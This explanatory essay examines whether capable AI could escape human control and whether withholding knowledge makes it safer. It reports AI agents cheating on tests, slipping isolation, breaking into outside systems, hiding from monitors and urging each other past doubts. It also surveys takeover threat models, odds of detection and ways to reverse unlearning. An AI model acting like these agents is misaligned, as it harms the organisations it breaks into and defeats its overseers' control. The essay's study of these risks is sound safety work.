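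Nobody knows how much AI would help people carry out dangerous procedures. Laws and treaties restrict direct experiments, so researchers usually measure how much it helps with similar but harmless ones. Governments also keep much of the relevant data secret.

In computer crime, an AI system can do much of the work as well as explain it. In November 2025, an AI company reported that attackers had used its models for 80% to 90% of the effort in one intrusion, and that people stepped in only for critical decisions. Carrying out an intrusion takes more reasoning than answering questions, but people still chose the target.

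### How a system could come to have aims of its own

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI system can be a danger by itself only if three conditions all hold. It must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. A customer service chatbot has far fewer opportunities than an agent that can rent computers and run code.

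The tendency doesn't require malice or consciousness. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned an aim that produced the intended behaviour only while the coin stayed where it had been in training. People could also deliberately give a system a harmful aim or release a highly independent one, a possibility that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises.

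### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models bypassed both restrictions, turned an internal system into a message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. In the process, they exploited several previously unknown flaws.

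The agents were trying to cheat on their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating. But they had read the test's public paper and code, so they expected the grader to also check how they had found it. OpenAI's own grader didn't, so the days of further intrusion could not have improved their scores.

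The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. The oldest of the three models recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real and carried on. Another suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was not, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The newest stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

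Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) drew the same conclusion about OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's fuller account a month later makes this less clear. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group of agents. Nobody had given them that aim, though it grew out of one they had been given.

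*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access, although its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. The article quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who explains that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time.

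The known damage was mostly small. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* notes that the cases involving US federal agencies did not show that agents had compromised any sensitive system.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in some form of deception. METR collected these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how often agents behave this way.

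The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven abilities that could help a system escape human control. The right-hand column below is not from the report, which came out before most of these incidents.

| Ability | Evidence from the incidents |
|---|---|
| Planning and acting independently | OpenAI's agents kept going for days and divided up the work |
| Deception | Present in many of METR's cases |
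| Inferring what people believe and want | Little evidence |
| Knowing its own situation | Often mistaken |
| Evading oversight | Agents got round controls meant to isolate them |
| Persuasion | Agents influenced other agents, but there is little evidence about people |
| Copying itself to other computers | Anthropic found no attempt |

In February, the report said that AI systems were still well short of the abilities needed for loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't recover from simple errors. The July incidents have made some of that evidence out of date. The Singapore Consensus, from August, still says current abilities are insufficient, but it cites the February report to support this. The conclusion still seems right, because OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing.

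### Bostrom's six skills

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* asks which skills would let a system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" and what each is for.

- Intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent
- Strategising, to reach distant goals against opposition
- Social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
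- Hacking, to get hardware and money and to escape control
- Technology research, to build weapons and means of surveillance
- Economic productivity, to pay for everything else

The standard is extremely high. A skill counts as a superpower only if the system substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. The argument then has three premises:

1. A system could reach this level in at least one of the skills.
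2. It could use the skills it has to get the ones it lacks.
3. With enough of them, it could overcome all opposition.

The second premise is the weakest. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that human intelligence consists of many skills, some of which are largely unrelated and some of which even interfere with each other. The gap between AI's results in mathematics and in freelance work fits this. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require the skills to develop together naturally, because a system that is excellent at AI research could deliberately train a better negotiator, provided it had enough examples and feedback.

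Other people can also stop a system from turning one skill into another. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* worries about a trading system that gains trillions of dollars and uses them to buy other kinds of power. Another replies that people would close the stock markets before they let one trader own that much. The second premise is more plausible for hacking than for finance, because a system that has broken into a computer can use it without the owner's consent, while money is useful only as long as other people accept it.

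The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the third premise. Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, supports it by comparing people with other animals. Davis replies that much larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution brought no gain in power like the one people have over other animals, and he asks whether a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse.

A commenter adds that people 20,000 years ago lived much more like chimpanzees than like modern humans, because they lacked the knowledge later generations built up. Another replies that early humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Intelligence seems to have given people some advantage immediately and a far larger one after thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. A language model wouldn't need thousands of years to acquire that knowledge, because it is trained on much of what people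 have written.

### Methods that nobody has thought of

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares consider this an easy prediction, even though much else about AI's future is hard to foresee. Soares says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if the system didn't care about people at all and used the world's resources for its own purposes, people would tend to die as a side effect, even if it didn't hate anyone.

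Their case that people would lose a conflict with such a system has three premises. The first is that a better reasoner will find options its opponents haven't considered. A beginner playing a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win. Yudkowsky gave another example in 2022: someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct drawing of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because nobody then knew the physics. The second premise is that the laws of nature allow some decisive technology that people haven't invented. The third is that the system could make that technology work before anyone stopped it.

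The last premise is the hardest to defend, because the inventor of a new technology, unlike the chess champion, does not know all the rules. If a plan has ten untried steps, each with a 90% chance of working, all ten will work only about 35% of the time. Failure would also be much worse than a failed laboratory experiment, because it could alert people to the plan.

A good planner would prepare for failures. If each step has two independent methods, each with a 90% chance of working, and the system can switch to the second when the first fails, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan 90%. The system could also wait until its chances were better. But preparing alternatives takes resources, waiting gives its opponents time to improve, and two methods that rest on the same mistaken theory will fail together. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, lists the time needed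 to develop a decisive technology as one of the objections the book answers.

The July incidents support the first premise, at least for software. OpenAI's agents found flaws that the companies' own engineers had missed, and could test an idea within minutes. There is no comparable evidence for new physical technology, where each test takes much longer. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore strongest for an attack through computers, and relies on more speculative claims for physical inventions.

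### Enough copies at the human level

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks that neither superpowers nor unknown technologies are necessary. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* sets out his argument, which has four premises:

1. Developers build a system that can do whatever a skilled person can do remotely from a computer.
2. Training it takes so much computing power that the same hardware can then run several hundred million copies for about a year.
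3. The copies cooperate against humanity.
4. A group of that size and ability could find somewhere safe from shutdown and gather enough resources to win.

The second premise follows from a simple division:

copies = computing used in training / computing one copy uses in a year

Suppose that training an AI system takes 10^30 operations and running a copy takes 10^14 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. The hardware used for training could then run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky notes that a number of this size would equal 5% to 10% of the world's workforce and outnumber the US armed forces by more than 100 to one. But if each copy needed 100 times as much computing to reach the human level, there would be only about 3 million, roughly the workforce of a large company. They could still earn money to rent more hardware.

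The third premise, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument, is the weakest. Until recently there was little reason to expect separate agents to cooperate without instructions, but in 2026 they did. The first message on OpenAI's internal message board was one agent's request for a missing file. Later, some agents looked for flaws while others handled communication, and they offered each other help in their own specialities. According to Fortune (2026), independent researchers found that agents had also made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki, where they shared tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. When moderators began to delete the pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

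The cooperation was far from perfect. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. They trusted each other too much, so one agent could pass a bad aim on to the rest. When one agent paused because it had doubts about an unauthorised action, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

This is good evidence that agents can organise themselves without being told to, but it isn't enough to support Karnofsky's argument. The agents were all OpenAI's and were working to pass the same test. A takeover would probably require agents from many companies, including those that people use for protection, to put each other's success ahead of their users' tasks. A human conspiracy of that size would soon leak. If each of a million members independently had a one in 100,000 chance of confessing, about ten would. Copies of one model are not independent, though, so perhaps none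 would confess, or nearly all of them would.

### What the system would have to know

Some of the knowledge that all three arguments require is public, some is private, and some doesn't exist until somebody tries something.

A system would first have to know its own situation. It can learn from research papers and company reports how developers train, test and monitor models, but it has to infer whether it is currently being tested and who will read its output, because that information is private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that regularly recognise tests as tests. In Anthropic's incidents, models mistook the real world for a test, while OpenAI's agents trusted public information about a grader that worked differently in private. A system can check such guesses by probing its surroundings, but somebody may notice.

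Knowledge of people and institutions is more scattered. Anyone can read the law, a ministry's organisation chart or a psychology textbook, but only a few insiders know whose advice a minister trusts or which warnings a bank's security staff ignore, and some of that knowledge is tacit. Even a government doesn't know how it would respond to a hostile AI system, because it has never faced one. Better reasoning would narrow the possibilities, but only as far as the limits on prediction allow.

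Missing knowledge is easiest to get in software. Much of the world's code is public, and a system can practise on its own copy thousands of times without anyone noticing. An organisation's passwords and settings are meant to be private, but the credentials that OpenAI's agents first used at Hugging Face were already exposed on the internet. Anthropic's models got in through basic weaknesses, without needing any new discovery.

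Most of the science of the physical world is public, but companies keep much of their manufacturing know-how private. A new device has to be tested to find out whether it works, and a system that had only computers would need people or robots to build anything. The most likely early danger is therefore a system that gains control of computers and money and gets people to do the physical work for it.

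### An advantage is enough

A system wouldn't have to know all of this to be dangerous. A chess program can beat every human without knowing the best move in most positions, as long as it makes fewer serious mistakes than its opponent. Bostrom also defines an AI's "superpowers" relative to the abilities of others, so a system with large gaps in its knowledge could still be dangerous if its opponents had worse gaps or responded too slowly.

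Defenders can use AI too. If AI improved attackers and defenders by the same amount, neither would gain an advantage. In the final of a US government competition, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and the software's owner can repair such flaws before an attacker finds them. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can use a new tool immediately, while a hospital or power company must first check that it is reliable.

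Attackers and defenders also face different odds. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 computers, and each has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. There is a 63% chance that at least one has such a flaw. If AI helps the defenders remove nine flaws in ten, this falls to about 10%. But to gain lasting power, a system has to remain hidden after it gets in. If each of its actions has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that it completes 100 of them undetected is less than 1%.

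Sceptics add that power depends on more than skill. In the comments on Understanding AI, Lee argues that people are most easily persuaded by those they trust and meet face to face. An AI system starts with no friends and can't meet anyone, so he expects it to be at a huge disadvantage. Other readers argue that it would have to compete with many AI systems working for people, and that businesses would already have taken the easy ways to make money.

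These are good reasons to doubt that a single system could take over soon after it was switched on, but they are weaker for a system that people have used for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that people who become attached to an AI system may want to free it from its restrictions. Karnofsky expects companies to run huge numbers of AI workers because it is profitable, and eventually to let them operate machines and weapons. Such a system wouldn't have to seize resources or collect local knowledge from outside, since its employers would have given it both. The "balance of power" between many AI systems protects people only if enough of them stay on people's side.

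Karnofsky thinks there would probably be warning signs, but compares them to those before a revolution, when people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly. In 2026, people missed early signs even though nothing like a revolution was happening. An OpenAI team saw agents using the internal message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what it meant. The alert that uncovered the whole operation came on 19 July. Two of the three organisations that Claude models had entered did not notice until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

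Monitoring has since improved. When an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot from a restricted environment, software flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to The Indian Express' *From Australia's Medicare to US government websites*. That agent did little to disguise its actions, and one that understood the monitoring better would be much harder to catch.

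## Whether withholding knowledge makes a capable reasoner safe

Monitoring can only catch a system that is already able to do harm, but developers can also try to make the system less capable of harm. If a harmful plan needs both knowledge and reasoning, removing either should help. Weaker reasoning would make a model less useful for nearly every purpose, whereas few customers would miss the details of how to make a weapon. Developers also choose a model's training data, so knowledge looks easier to remove.

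### Unlearning

Developers first tried to remove knowledge through unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it does badly on a dangerous subject but stays good at everything else. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of text about the subject.

Unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of further training, each a single adjustment of the weights, can usually bring the knowledge back. In the paper's tests, the protection from circuit breaking quickly wore off even with further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them, and the developer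 can't recall the copies.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning a subject at all by filtering its training text. They chose biology that is related to weapons but harmless enough to publish.

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed.
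3. The strict version of the filter discarded all the others. A milder version, for the last phase of training, had a small classifier read them and keep those that looked harmless.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

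The standard multiple-choice test for this subject can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a second test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and they showed no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects.

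O'Brien and colleagues next tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as unlearning did. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text in the original training, and the computing costs less than $100, according to Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Getting good text to retrain on may be a bigger obstacle. The documents and test questions for this harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to get.

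The filter could not stop a model from using knowledge in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. In the notation used earlier, the filter lowers K, but a prompt can raise it again, and the filter doesn't reduce the model's ability to use it. Circuit breaking did block the use of supplied knowledge, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied text.

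A search engine can automatically supply a model with text containing the knowledge withheld from it. O'Brien and colleagues answer that if a model can find the facts online, so can the person using it, and the model adds little. This is a fair reply for a model that only repeats what it finds, but a much better reasoner could combine information from papers the person wouldn't understand.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise without specific knowledge.

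### Later filtering

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by only 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The other tests showed no significant loss.

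An Anthropic employee who works on safeguards later said the company had decided against relying on this method for chemical and biological weapons because removing only very specific information had little effect, and removing enough to matter would probably have taken out a broad range of chemistry and biology. The company hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether a better filter would have done more. OpenAI does filter out hazardous biology, at least for the open-weight model it released in 2025, according to model documentation quoted in Fortune (2025).

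A finer filter may do less damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Short passages matter because models can learn a surprising amount from them. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted it.

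Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject would be worse at recognising what to refuse.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering by alternating normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with a model trained on unfiltered text, a model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

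### Rebuilding what was left out

Filtering facts out of the training data would be useless against a model that could work them out. The best evidence on this comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who trained models on protein sequences instead of sentences. They used five model sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and trained with and without viral proteins.

One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore gained about 36% as much from size as the unfiltered ones, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. For other proteins, they gained 99% as much. Larger filtered models inferred something about viruses from the rest of biology, but they fell further behind models of the same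 size trained without the filter. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering had more effect on larger models.

So making a network bigger doesn't by itself restore the missing knowledge. These experiments are much weaker evidence about reasoning, because none of the models worked through a problem at length before answering. The experiments measured something close to P(K, ε), performance with almost no thinking, but the worry about a superintelligence is about P(K, C), performance with its full capacity for thought. The largest language model in these studies was also tiny compared with DeepSeek's, which has 1.6 trillion weights.

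There are reasons to expect stronger models to be better at recovering withheld knowledge. The model that identified Paris did so from a list of distances in training text that never named the city, so a model may still be able to infer a fact after every plain statement of it has been deleted. People also discovered every existing dangerous technology starting from less knowledge than a filtered model would have.

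A reasoner can rebuild a withheld fact without experiments only if the fact follows from what the reasoner still knows. Mathematical results do, so withholding a theorem from a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would achieve very little. But theory alone mostly can't identify the best material for a light bulb filament. Even if good theory could cut Edison's 1,600 candidates to 50, somebody would still have to test the 50.

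Developers could remove the neighbouring knowledge too, but that knowledge also makes a model useful. A filter broad enough to stop a strong reasoner from deducing weapons biology would probably have removed much of the knowledge Claude used to design antibodies for allergies. Better models may also learn more from whatever the filter misses. If a filter catches 99% of a million relevant documents, 10,000 remain, which could be plenty for a model that learns well from little data.

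O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* work, has since warned companies against treating filtering as a robust solution, and expects even aggressive filtering to fail as models improve. That seems right. Filtering protects against someone who downloads a small open-weight model and lacks the text to retrain it, but it would give very little protection against a superintelligence that could search the internet and order experiments.

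### Beginners in the laboratory

How much protection filtering gives also depends on whether a lack of written knowledge is what stops people. Experts disagree, and until recently the hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus, and nobody gave them technical help. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

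Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though even this could have been chance. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that tacit knowledge is easier to show than to write down.

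This trial can't rule out that AI helped. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Across all five tasks combined, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is better evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models than against a moderate one.

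Poor manual skill explained fewer of the failures than it first appeared to. In one task, participants had to choose materials from a list on a computer and then assemble them in the laboratory. Of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials, 56 seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 finished. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks and chat records and found that many people had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method.

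| People counted as having chosen correctly | Number | Share who then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original count | 56 | 21% |
| Recount from the notebooks | 29 | 41% |

The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so the others might not have succeeded as often even with good advice. Still, much of the failure happened before the lab work began. The participants already had the information they needed for the choice, and the AI models often reasoned about it badly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

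AI helped beginners much more with biology tasks done on a computer, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Together, these studies suggest that a lack of practical skill limits beginners, but that poor advice also held them back, and the advice is improving. Beginners may also be the wrong people to study, because someone who already has laboratory skills lacks only the knowledge and the plan, which a model can supply.

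### Scientist AI

Withholding knowledge from a system doesn't change its goals. Bengio has proposed removing the goals instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes his "Scientist AI", which would keep its knowledge and use it only to explain the world and answer questions.

It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and judges how probable each one is. A separate inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Roughly,

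P(answer) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

where the sum runs over the theories. Suppose somebody asks whether a new pesticide would cause serious harm. One theory, with a probability of 90%, puts the risk at 0.1%, and another, with a probability of 10%, puts it at 30%. The answer is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3%. A system that trusted only its favourite theory would have said 0.1%.

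Bengio and his co-authors want people to use such a system for scientific research, for checking what AI agents propose to do, and eventually for designing smarter AI safely. To keep it from developing goals, they would train it towards an objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the world. They also suggest asking it only about hypothetical situations. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. People could instead ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast, so the system couldn't become more accurate by causing a panic.

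The main objection is that anyone could turn the system into an agent. A short program could query it for the action that would best achieve some goal, carry out that action, and repeat. The system would still have all the dangerous knowledge and reasoning, so a user would only have to supply the goal. Defenders reply that the system wouldn't start this by itself, so people could deal with the danger by controlling who may use it. They add that it could act as a guard, by estimating the chance that an agent's next action will do harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high. This is a good answer for companies that want a guard, but it does little about a company or government that prefers to run its agent without one.

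### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, had already questioned whether a superintelligence must resemble a mind with goals. On this view, a growing collection of AI services, including some that develop new services, could become able to do almost anything. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, returns the translated page and stops.

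A drug company could use one service to search the literature, another to design molecules and a third to look for side effects, while its staff decided what to do next. A collection of such services might exceed human reasoning in every field even though none of them had long-term plans. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, Drexler accepted that people would also build agents, but described them as products of this system rather than its centre.

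Critics object that agents are too useful to remain marginal. Staff who pass results from one service to the next are slow and expensive, so companies will want a system that does the whole job. AI companies have moved quickly towards agents since 2019. In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, Alexander (2019) also raises the concern that malicious people could misuse the services, which could be dangerous even without goals of their own.

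Drexler argues that people can get the benefits of superintelligence without giving any system open-ended aims, and can use advanced services to control the agents they do build. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is mixed evidence for this. Each agent had a bounded task, to pass one item on a test, but nobody had reliably limited the time and computers it could use, so the agents went on for days and took over other machines. A bounded task is therefore not enough unless something outside the system enforces the limits.

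### One model with two sets of safeguards

In practice, Anthropic keeps both the knowledge and the agents, and restricts who can use them. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company kept this arrangement for the 5.1 versions. It did so again in November with Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5.2, which organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use.

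Fable 5's safeguards passed high-risk questions about computer security, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete such requests. The safeguards therefore withheld reasoning, but only for certain questions. They affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some harmless ones.

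Unlike filtering, restricting access lets the developer change the rules within a day and still give a cancer researcher the full model. But the dangerous knowledge remains in the weights, so anyone who steals them gets all of it. A user who keeps trying may also get past the safeguards, although the company may notice and close the account first. Restricting access can't protect an open-weight model. And because it applies only to users, it would not have stopped agents from misusing their abilities during a company's own tests.

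A newer method tries to combine filtering with controlled access. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to store each kind of dangerous knowledge in a separate module, which the developer can switch off for most users and on for trusted ones. At sizes up to 5 billion weights, one model trained this way behaved much like several models that each had different subjects filtered out. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, hasn't used the method in any model it sells and isn't sure it ever will. A thief who took the model's whole file would get the modules too. Switching off a module also has the same weakness as filtering, because the rest of the model can still reason about whatever an ordinary user puts in the prompt.
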